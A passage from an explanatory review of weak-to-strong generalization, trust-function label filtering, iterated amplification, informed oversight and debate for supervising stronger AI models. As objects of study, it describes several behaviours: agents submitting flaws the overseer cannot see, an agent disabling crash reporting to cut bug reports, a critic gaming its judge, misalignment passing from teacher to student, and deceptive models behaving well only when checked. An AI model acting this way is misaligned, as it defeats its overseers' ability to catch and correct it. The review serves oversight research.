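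The small model is an imperfect stand-in for a person. People make different mistakes, which a student trained on a great deal of human writing may copy more easily. The researchers also have true labels for scoring the student, which nobody would have for a task beyond human ability. The student in these experiments is also not deceptive. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yang, Shen and colleagues in which strong models met a weak supervisor's standards on questions within its knowledge but remained misaligned on the others.

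### The misfit inequality

Several proofs connect the student's improvement to its "misfit", which is how far its predictions end up from the supervisor's labels. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, summarise them as

$$\text{student's error}\le\text{supervisor's error}-\text{misfit}+\varepsilon.$$

Suppose two code changes look the same to the student, and each has a 50% chance of being faulty. The supervisor gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so its mean squared error is 0.04. The student learns the average, 0.5, as in the theory section, so its misfit is 0.04 and its error is zero.

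Now suppose the supervisor gives them 0.8 and 0.6, for an error of 0.05. The student predicts 0.7 for both, so the misfit is only 0.01, and the student's error is 0.04. The student avoids the part of the supervisor's error that it can't fit but reproduces the rest, which is the supervisor's general tendency to overstate the risk.

In both cases $\varepsilon$ is zero. Earlier proofs, beginning with one by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur in 2024, assumed that the average of any two models the student could learn is also a model it could learn. This is usually false for neural-network classifiers. Xu and colleagues prove a version without that assumption and give a formula for $\varepsilon$, which is zero if the student's predictions equal the average prediction of all the supervisors that might have produced that student.

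Disagreement with the supervisor is therefore not a good sign in itself. A student that answered at random would have a large misfit, but $\varepsilon$ would also be large. The formula for $\varepsilon$ contains the student's error, so calculating $\varepsilon$ requires true labels.

### Filtering the weak labels

If the weak supervisor's wrong labels harm the student, finding and removing them may help. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to identify these labels. The network takes the supervisor's internal activations at the last token of its answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

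For multiple-choice questions, they trained this trust function on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions with known answers. They then used it to score the supervisor's answers on five other benchmarks and fine-tuned the student on the highest-scoring answers. The supervisors were the smallest models in two families. Qwen3's, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered 52.6% of the test questions correctly, and OLMo 2's, with 1 billion, answered 43.1%. The table gives the students' average accuracy in per cent.

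| Student's training | OLMo 2, 7 billion | OLMo 2, 13 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 73.8 | 72.0 | 79.4 |
| Random sample of weak labels | 69.3 | 74.7 | 78.5 | 86.0 |
| Weak labels given with high confidence | 69.2 | 75.1 | 78.8 | 85.7 |
| Weak labels chosen by the trust function | 73.7 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 87.1 |
| True labels | 73.8 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 87.0 |

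Training on the filtered labels was statistically indistinguishable from training on true labels for five of the eight students, which varied in size, significantly better for one and significantly worse for two.

The largest Qwen student had the most striking result, 87.1% with filtered labels against 87.0% with true labels, but we can learn little about the filter from it. The same student reached 86.0% on a random sample of weak labels, although the supervisor probably got about half of them wrong. Filtering raised the share of correct labels to about 98% but added only 1.1 points to the student's score. The student was already so far ahead of its supervisor before training that it would have "recovered" 78% of the gap by Burns and colleagues' measure. The larger OLMo student is better evidence because it gained less than a point from the random sample and about 7 points from the filtered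 labels.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used the true labels to set the number of training examples. For each benchmark, they counted the examples the supervisor had answered correctly and trained students on that many, up to 2,000. The students trained on true labels got the same number of examples, and might have done better with more.

They also tried mathematics, training a trust function on one set of problems and applying it to a harder one. A Qwen3 student with 8 billion parameters solved 18.9% of AIME contest problems before training, 26.0% after reinforcement learning on random weak labels, 26.6% with filtered labels and 27.4% with true labels. Since Qwen models sometimes improve even with random rewards, a test on a Llama model is more informative. The Llama model scored 45.8% on a set of mathematics problems before training and 43.0% after training on random weak labels from a small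 Gemma model. With filtered labels it scored 51.1%, close to the 51.7% with true labels.

In chess puzzles, training on filtered labels sometimes worked better than training on true ones. The largest Qwen student found the best move in 44.1% of puzzles after training on filtered labels from a supervisor that scored only 6.9%, and in 39.9% after training on the puzzle database's own answers. The advantage came mostly from which puzzles the filter kept. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the database's, the student still scored 43.6%. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but this doesn't explain the gain, because a random sample of equal difficulty gave only 35.9%. With OLMo, the largest student scored 41.5% after training on filtered labels, far below the 54.5% it reached with true ones.

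They also used each trained student as the supervisor for the next larger one. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 48.2% of chess puzzles when trained at the end of this chain, compared with 44.1% when trained directly by the smallest model. Chess suited this test because the puzzle database is big enough to supply labelled examples for several rounds.

### How much verified data the filter needs

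Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured the quality of a trust function by the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A useless trust function would score 0.5. For chess, the score was 0.76 with 100 verified examples, 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The software company's 500 verified changes might therefore be enough for a rough filter, though code changes may be harder to judge than chess moves.

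The verified examples have to resemble the task. A trust function trained on chess scored only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions. The one trained on MMLU averaged 0.92 on the five other benchmarks with the Qwen supervisor, scoring almost exactly 1 on three of them and 0.85 and 0.76 on the other two. Near-perfect scores are surprising on questions the trust function had supposedly never seen. MMLU's training questions may overlap with those three benchmarks, in which case the trust function had already learned from the true answers to the shared questions. Repeating the experiment without any shared questions would settle this. Until then, 0.85 and 0.76 are probably the better guide to how well it works on new benchmarks.

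A company would also have to decide how high a score is high enough. Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose checking a small verified sample from the new task. If $n$ of the verified examples score above a threshold and a share $\hat r$ of those are wrong, then with probability $1-\delta$ the true error rate above that threshold is at most

$$\hat r+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose the company wants to be 95% sure that no more than 10% of the labels it keeps are wrong. With 500 verified changes above the threshold, the square root is 5.5 percentage points, so the threshold passes with up to 22 mistakes. With 100, the square root is 12 points, which exceeds the 10% limit, so the threshold fails even if all 100 labels are right. The guarantee also assumes that the company fixed the threshold in advance. If it tries many thresholds and picks one that passes, it needs a stricter test.

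### Deciding when to ignore the supervisor

Lang and colleagues estimate what the student knows instead of what the supervisor knows. They use science questions with true answers from the ARC benchmark to train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. When the predicted probability is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

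They tested this on three benchmarks converted to yes-or-no questions. The student was an older Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the supervisor was one with 1.8 billion. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Science | Reading | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 83.8 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| Student trained on all weak labels | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Best of five other methods | 89.6 | 83.3 | 83.0 |
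| Selective training | 90.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Student trained on true labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

Selective training did best on all three, but it recovered less than half of the gap on two of them. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, it recovered 65% of the gap in science and only 15% in reading. One of the other methods, from Burns and colleagues, adds the student's own confident predictions to its targets whether or not they are likely to be right. That method made the student worse than its supervisor on the reading task with GPT-2's labels.

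The true ARC answers account for some of the improvement. On the common-sense questions, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 82.3% when the student learned to predict what it knew but the researchers did not use those predictions. It rose to 83.9% when they used the predictions to choose labels and also adjusted for similar questions. The five other methods had no ARC answers to learn from, so comparing with them overstates the benefit of choosing labels selectively.

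How well this method works also depends on how similar the verified data is to the new task. After the student trained only on science questions, its prediction of its own knowledge scored 0.89 on the other science questions by the same ranking measure as before, and about 0.8 on reading and common sense. It scored 0.48 on school mathematics, slightly worse than chance. Training on mathematics questions raised the mathematics score to 0.69, so the student could judge its own answers there to some extent.

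### Critiques in place of labels

A supervisor that cannot solve a problem may still notice that an answer ignores one of the conditions. Jin and colleagues therefore have the weak model critique the strong model's answers, which the strong model then revises.

Critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 model helped a 14-billion-parameter one without any training. On an instruction-following benchmark, the larger model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts on 77.8% of tasks without critiques and on 90.8% with them. On difficult science questions, the figures were 83.8% and 90.4%.

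Some of this may come from having a second try, because the strong model answered only once in the runs without critiques. Jin and colleagues also reused a single critique across all 16 attempts, choosing where possible one that had previously turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The success rate on the instruction tasks was still 88.0%, so the content of the critique can't have mattered much there. It mattered more in science, where the success rate was 83.3% with the harmful critique and 92.4% with one that had previously corrected a mistake. Having the strong model revise its answers without a critique would show how much the weak model contributed.

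To make the improvement permanent, Jin and colleagues use the weaker model's critique as the teacher's privileged information in on-policy self-distillation.

Jin and colleagues keep a critique only if the strong model's revised answer is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness. Checking the answer requires the true answer or a reliable verifier, which a weak supervisor lacks, so it can't select the critiques on its own. A correct revision also doesn't show that the critique helped, since a strong model that was right the first time can ignore a useless critique and still be correct.

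With this filter, average accuracy on the instruction tasks rose from 61.6% to 68.7% at the best checkpoint. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds of training, then fell back to 39.3% after ten. Jin and colleagues compare these results only with those of the untrained model. Since their filter already identifies correct answers, the obvious comparison is with a student trained on its own correct answers without a critic, as in the self-training methods of the previous section. If that student improved as much, the gains could be attributed to the verified answers rather than the critic.

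### Choosing a supervisor

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that the most accurate of several weak supervisors can be the wrong choice for a company, because the student inherits only the errors it can represent. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

Numbers like these can arise when the student can represent only part of the supervisor's error. Suppose the supervisor's error of 5 consists of one part of size 4 and another of size 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. If the student can represent only the smaller part, it inherits only that part and its error is $2+1=3$. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is $2+4=6$.

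Without true labels, researchers can't tell whether a student is more accurate than its supervisor. Li and Cai describe two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the resulting students are identical, and only the true labels differ. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error 3 lower than that supervisor's in one situation and 1 higher in the other.

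Fortunately, the number of true labels needed to choose well depends on how many supervisors there are, not on the size of the student. Suppose the company trains a student on each of $m$ supervisors and uses $n$ true labels to decide how to weight them. With 0-or-1 labels, the expected squared error exceeds that of the best weighting by at most

$$\frac{m-1}{n}.$$

With five supervisors, 400 true labels keep this excess below 0.01. The software company's 500 labels would be enough if it also had many unlabelled changes on which to compare the students' predictions.

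The company could instead use its true labels to train the student directly. In an idealised setting with normally distributed data, Li and Cai calculate that the weak supervisors stop being worth using at around

$$n\approx\frac{\sigma^2\,(d-k)}{R},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the true labels, $d$ measures the complexity of the task, $k$ is at most $m-1$, and $R$ is the avoidable error that remains with the best weighting of the supervisors. With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $d=100$, $k=4$ and $R=0.02$, that is 1,200 labels. With fewer, weak supervision is better than true labels alone. If the supervisors were good enough to halve $R$, it would remain better up to 2,400.

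These results apply to squared error and to students whose predictions are linear in the training labels, such as a simple output layer trained on top of a fixed network. They cover fine-tuning a whole language model only if a linear approximation to it holds. All the experiments are synthetic, and Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy is misleading in practice. The chess results of Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest that accuracy can be misleading. The OLMo supervisor solved 28.5% of the puzzles and the Qwen supervisor only 6.9%, yet the largest Qwen student scored 44.1%, against 41.5% for its OLMo counterpart. This comparison doesn't isolate the supervisor's effect, because the students also belonged to different families.

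### Limits of refining weak labels

The strong model can also improve the weak labels before training on them. In label refinement, it reads some of the weak model's answers as examples and then writes its own. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) study how good the result can be.

They assume that the strong model can already behave in several ways and that alignment only changes how often it behaves in each way. For example, a model might answer politely 20% of the time and rudely 80% of the time, while its developers want it always to be polite. A weak model has learned to be polite but makes factual mistakes.

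Training directly on the weak model's answers teaches the strong model to be polite but also passes on some of the weak model's mistakes. With refinement, the strong model uses its own knowledge, but it has to infer from the examples which behaviour the developers want. Suppose the odds that they want politeness start at 1 to 4, and a polite model is twice as likely as a rude one to produce each example. Four examples raise the odds to $2^4/4=4$ to 1, so 20% of the refined answers are still rude. Refining answers to more questions in the same way leaves that 20% unchanged.

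Putting more examples in the prompt would help in this case, since eight would reduce the share to under 2%. But if the weak model's clumsy answers look slightly more like the strong model's rude ones, each extra example makes the refined labels worse.

Somerstep and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, another approach can avoid both problems by first separating the strong model's behaviours and then using the weak data only to choose among them. They describe the general procedure as idealised and possibly impractical, but they tried a simple version on GPT-4o-mini, which started with a mixture of a desirable and an undesirable persona. They clustered the model's own answers, picked the cluster most similar to the weak models' answers, and fine-tuned the model on that cluster. The model learned the desired persona without losing accuracy. Training directly on the weak answers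 had reduced its accuracy, and refinement had only partly transferred the persona.

The near-perfect results with trust functions don't contradict this proof, because Uzunoğlu and colleagues had thousands of verified answers to similar questions. Those answers gave them information about the supervisor's mistakes that Somerstep and colleagues assume nobody has. The persona experiment used no such answers, but it was an easy case, because the strong model already produced the desired behaviour and the weak models' answers were close enough to that behaviour to identify the right cluster.

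## The case for and against using informed teachers to oversee stronger systems

Developers who want safer AI can use a privileged teacher to train two kinds of student. One is the system they want to make safe, such as a coding agent that learns from a teacher with access to later bug reports. The other is a cheap overseer that checks the work of other systems. The safety filter for ordinary processors is one example, and the software company's screener is another if an AI agent writes the code changes it reads.

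In both uses the student is weaker than its teacher, so the question of who checks the strongest model remains open. If the student is the coding agent, somebody still has to check the teacher. If the student is the screener, the coding agent may be more capable than both the screener and its teacher. In weak-to-strong generalization, the supervisor is weaker than the model it trains, while scalable oversight tries to strengthen the supervisor so that people can judge work they could not fully check on their own.

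### Overseers that know more

Suppose the company's coding agent is now a better programmer than any of its engineers. The engineers can still know things the agent did not know when it wrote a change, such as whether the service crashed the following week, how the change did on new tests, or what a confidential contract requires. They may also be able to read the agent's internal activations. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' trust function read a weak supervisor's activations, but it needed many verified answers.

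A screener trained on such outcomes can help the engineers choose which changes to test further. Suppose 2% of the agent's changes cause an outage, and half of those are among the tenth that the screener rates as riskiest. A change in that tenth has a 10% chance of causing an outage, compared with 1.1% for the rest. By testing only that tenth more thoroughly, the engineers could prevent up to half of the outages. This is probably the best argument for using privileged teachers in oversight, because nobody has to be a better programmer than the agent.

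### Iterated distillation and amplification

People can also try to build a more capable teacher out of weaker models. Paul Christiano's proposal for this, iterated distillation and amplification, is a loop:

1. Developers train a first model, $M_0$, to imitate a person's answers.
2. A person works with many copies of the current model, $M_k$. The person divides a hard question into parts, gives the parts to the copies and combines their answers. This is amplification.
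3. Developers train the next model, $M_{k+1}$, to give the group's answers directly. This is distillation.
4. They return to step 2 with the new model.

With $H$ for the person,

$$M_{k+1}=\text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}(H,M_k)\big).$$

For example, a person might take a week to review a change that affects 40 files. If 40 copies of a model each review one file, the person only has to compare 40 short reports. The next model learns to review the whole change, and a person with 40 copies of that model could review a whole release.

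The group's advantage over the student is mostly extra computation. If the person uses no outside knowledge, the group's answers depend only on the question, so a capable enough student could learn to reproduce them. The imitation gap returns if the person relies on facts the student will not have.

The loop works only if hard questions divide into parts that the person and the current copies can handle, and if distillation preserves the group's good intentions as well as its ability. The group must also stay ahead of the model it is training, which is more plausible if models improve gradually than in sudden jumps.

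Errors can also build up. Suppose each copy gets 1% of its parts wrong, a question has 20 parts, and one wrong part makes the whole answer wrong. If the person misses these mistakes, the group is wrong 18% of the time. A student that copied the group perfectly would have the same error rate. A group that needed correct answers from 20 such students would succeed only 2% of the time. Taking a majority vote of three copies on each part would cut the first group's error rate from 18% to 0.6%, but only if the copies made mistakes independently, which copies of one model often don't.

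The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a critique of the proposal with some of Christiano's replies. According to the critique, his answers to some difficulties make others worse, and no single version of the scheme overcomes all of them.

### The informed oversight problem

In distillation, the student can either copy the group's answers (imitation) or write its own answers for the group to score (reward). Rewards let the student find better answers than the group would have written, but they also encourage answers that the group overrates.

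Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, explains why this can happen even if the overseer is smarter than the system in training. The trainee $A$ chooses an output $y$, whose true value is $U(y)$, and receives a reward $B(y)$ from the overseer. The reward works as intended if the trainee cannot predict the overseer's errors. One way to write this condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(y)-B(y)\;\big|\;\text{what }A\text{ knows}\,\big]=0\quad\text{for every }y\text{ that }A\text{ could choose}.$$

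If this holds, the output with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected value.

Suppose the coding agent can submit either of two changes that look the same to the overseer, one sound and one with a hidden flaw. A sound change is worth 1 and a flawed one is worth −1. The overseer correctly estimates that 10% of changes that look like these are flawed, so it gives each a reward of $0.9-0.1=0.8$. The agent can distinguish the two changes, but because they earn the same reward, training doesn't favour the sound one. If the flawed change runs slightly faster and therefore earns 0.81, training favours the flawed change.

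The reward of 0.8 was right on average for past changes, but it stops being right once the agent can choose changes using information the overseer lacks.

Arbital uses two examples to show that an honest agent can't always easily prove its work is sound. An agent that has filled in part of a Sudoku can prove its entries are right by revealing the full solution, so the overseer can reward it for doing that. But an agent that offers a picture of a cat has no short proof that the picture contains no hidden message. Revealing a hidden message would prove that something is wrong, but an agent that hid one would have no reason to reveal it.

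One proposed remedy is to let the overseer see the agent's thought processes, but Arbital notes that the overseer would then have to understand how the agent's mind works. Another is to reward the agent for informative explanations, but Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation sometimes lowers the overseer's opinion of the action. A comment on the Arbital entry adds that the agent might choose actions because there is a lot to explain about them rather than because they are good.

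*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes rare but severe penalties. Suppose the agent gains 1 from an undetected flaw, and inspections catch only 1% of flaws. With a penalty $P$, the expected gain from a flaw is $0.99-0.01P$, so $P$ must be greater than 99 to deter flaws. No penalty deters flaws that inspections can never find. If inspections also wrongly flag 1% of sound changes, both kinds of change have the same expected penalty and the deterrent disappears. Learning would also be slow, because only one flawed change in a hundred would receive a penalty.

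A privileged teacher solves the problem only if its extra information reveals what the trainee knows. For example, bug reports would reveal a flaw that crashes the service, but perhaps not one that quietly leaks data.

### Outcomes that are missing, late or misleading

Even where outcomes would reveal a flaw, the company may learn them too late. If it waits 90 days before labelling a change "clean", an agent that submits 200 changes a day will have submitted 18,000 before the first gets that label. If a failure is irreversible, a label that arrives afterwards may be useless.

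If the engineers reject a change, nobody learns whether it would have caused an outage, so the training data leave out many of the changes that looked most dangerous.

The agent may also influence the outcome that its overseer measures. If it earns rewards for changes that lead to few bug reports, training could favour a change that switches off crash reporting. A teacher that sees those reports would then be misinformed and pass the error on to its students.

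### Faults that pass from teacher to student

A student may also inherit its teacher's faults through data that look harmless, which Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes this earlier work, in which a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls came to prefer them too. Students also became misaligned after training on filtered numbers, code or reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

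*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) reports a measurable transfer of preferences in fewer than 20% of its 25 runs on five models. But the training examples it describes include a question about the student's favourite animal, with "owl" as the answer. This differs from the original experiment, so the result is weak evidence against the original finding.

Askin and colleagues studied how the effect depends on the training method. They fine-tuned a model to give harmful responses in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and used it as the teacher. The student was the same model without this fine-tuning and learned from the teacher on harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of a Llama student's responses that were both harmful and coherent, averaged over four teachers.

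| Training method | Varied prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Matching its probabilities on that text | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |

The rate was 6.7% for the student before training and 83.3% for the teachers. On-policy distillation passed the fault to the student even though the student wrote all the text and the teacher only scored it. Removing harmful student responses before each update did not prevent this.

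Checking the training text would not have been enough either. When the student matched the teacher's probabilities on the correct reference answers to the mathematics problems, its rate of harmful responses still rose to 21.8%. The company could therefore verify all 10,000 labels and still pass on a fault through the teacher's probabilities.

To separate the teacher's influence from that of the data, Askin and colleagues used two teachers based on Qwen3, one misaligned on medical tutoring and the other on summarizing sports articles. A student of the medical teacher gave harmful responses 52.8% of the time when it trained on text from a medically misaligned model and 51.7% when the text came from a sports-misaligned one. A student of the sports teacher did so 12.8% of the time with the medical model's text and 16.4% with the sports model's. They conclude that the teacher determines which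 areas are most affected, while the data determine how much the student inherits.

The effect can also be useful. An aligned teacher brought misaligned students back almost to their original behaviour, even when the text came from the harmful data that had misaligned them. The teacher and student in these experiments started as the same model, as they do in self-distillation, so the results don't show whether a fault would pass as easily between unrelated models.

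Africa and Mani found a case in which a more capable source of labels was less helpful. They studied consistency training, in which a model learns from its own outputs, often after a check that they agree. In one test, the student was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained to cheat on its tasks, for example by writing code that works only for known test cases. Consistency training reduced the cheating. Replacing some of the training labels with labels from an ordinary Llama model of the same size reduced it further, but using a 70-billion-parameter model instead made the reduction smaller.

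This result comes from one student with one fault, and it does not show that the larger model was faulty. Its answers may have been harder for the small model to learn from. Africa and Mani's wider results give a stronger reason not to treat agreement as verification. Across their main experiments, consistency training reduced sycophancy (here, accepting a user's wrong answer) in only a quarter of 174 runs and increased it in most of the others.

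### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate addresses cases that only evidence against an answer can settle. In the version Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue before a weaker judge, and each can win by exposing the other's errors.

In many early debate experiments, the debaters had read a long passage, and the judge had to answer a question about it without seeing it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, explain that debate could beat "consultancy", in which one model argues unopposed, but that its advantage weakened when the judge could see the passage. Some of the benefit therefore came from giving the judge information rather than helping it reason. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see the whole problem.

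These experiments generally measured how often the judge was right. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object that judge accuracy can be high even without oversight. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything it said would therefore be right over 90% of the time, but a model that chose to lie would always fool that judge.

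They propose measuring how much the judge rewards honesty:

$$\text{agent score difference}=\log p_{\text{true}}-\log p_{\text{false}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an agent argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an agent argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. If the judge always accepts the answer the agent argues for, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

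Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried a version of this measure on 100 problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some agents also had a calculator that the judge lacked, which gave them better tools but no extra knowledge of the problem. Debate gave the strongest incentive for honesty, while consultancy did worse than a judge deciding alone. The test used models that were told to lie, so its results may not apply to a model that deceives without being told to.

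Another 2025 study, by Engels, Baek and colleagues, examined how oversight changes as the overseen system gets stronger. Elasky and colleagues report that it covered debate, war games, the party game Mafia and hidden flaws in code, and rated the players with chess-style Elo scores. Debate worked best at a given difference in rating, but oversight succeeded less often in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. That is a problem for plans such as Christiano's that rely on a chain of overseers. If each of four oversight steps has an independent 80% chance of succeeding, the chance that all four succeed is only 41%.

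Elasky and colleagues then tested debate without hidden passages. A stronger model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, and another instance of the same model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree with it. The weaker judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments. The score is macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the answer itself.

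| Stronger model and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the critic's view instead of testing it. These differences may explain why debate helped in some pairings and not others, but with only five pairings, that is still a hypothesis. The gain in the first pairing also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

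The judge could see the same problem and answer as the critic, so these gains came from the critic's greater ability. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than from later rebuttals. The wrong answers were mostly honest mistakes, so the experiment does not test whether debate would catch a deliberate lie.

### Debate as a training reward

A judge that gives good verdicts on a fixed set of answers may do much worse once its verdicts are used to train a model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as both solver and critic, writing solutions to contest-style mathematics problems and then arguing against each one. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged eight times whether the final answer was correct. If six votes accepted it, for example, the solver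 earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge did not change during training, and the rewards did not use the true answers.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less reliable, and the solver's accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with training on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

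This figure is not comparable with the gap recovered in the weak-to-strong experiments, where the baseline is the supervisor's own accuracy. The judge's own accuracy on the problems was 66.7%. With that as the baseline, training without a critic recovered 56% of the gap and debate recovered 76%.

The stability matters more than the extra 2 points, because a developer without true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked. But the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower training may explain some of the stability.

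The critic could also exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped it from explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which debate improved the solver's accuracy but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They note that the model in that study could already solve most of its easier problems before training, and think this is why the researchers restricted its reasoning.

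In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the solver exploited a weaker judge sooner, but adding a rebuttal offset this. Elasky and colleagues saw no such benefit from rebuttals, but they measured only individual verdicts, not the effects of training.

Debate does not fully solve the informed oversight problem here, because the critic had access to the written solution but not the solver's private reasoning. If the solver had information about a flaw that was not detectable from the solution, the critic might have had no more information about it than the judge.

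### Can the two approaches work together?

Jan Leike, a co-author of the Burns et al. paper, argues in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023) that the two approaches are complementary. For example, people could judge debates, and developers could then train their strongest model to generalize those judgements to new debates. Scalable oversight would improve the labels, and generalization would extend them to questions people had not judged. Developers could also train a model with one approach and check it with the other.

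Leike aims to align models with up to 10,000 times the effective training compute of human-level models, a target he calls an educated guess. As a rough estimate, he suggests that simple weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10, and the relative ease of checking answers another factor of 10 to 100. Scalable oversight would then have to cover the remaining factor of 10 to 100.

Leike also has doubts about weak-to-strong generalization, because using it on questions that nobody can check requires a "leap of faith". A model more capable than people would probably recognize when people were taking that leap, and a misaligned model could choose that moment to turn against its developers. He therefore prefers to use weak-to-strong generalization to check models or to reduce the number of labels that oversight needs. He also notes that his team had not yet studied how well a reward model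 trained this way holds up when another model is optimized against it.

Other researchers doubt that weak-to-strong generalization could pass an adversarial test, but expect some scalable oversight methods to pass. In such a test, a red team could supply a student that behaves badly only when people cannot check its answers. Training on weak labels for questions people can judge would correct little, because the student already behaves well on those questions. With debate, the overseer examines the suspect answers directly. Researchers can choose tasks with known answers, hide those answers from the judge, and count how many bad answers the judge accepts.

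This objection matters more if the student might be deceptive. When a student isn't deceptive, good results on questions with known answers are useful evidence of how it will do on similar questions that nobody can check. Those results may be weak evidence about a deceptive student, because it can behave differently when nobody can check its answers. Deception could also undermine debate, since a deceptive model that plays both solver and critic might hold back its best objections.

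One compromise is to train the student on difficult subjects where people can check its work, such as cryptography, and hope that good behaviour carries over to equally difficult subjects that are harder to check. This avoids relying on labels from a supervisor that doesn't understand the task. But a deceptive student might recognize which subjects people can check and behave well only in those.
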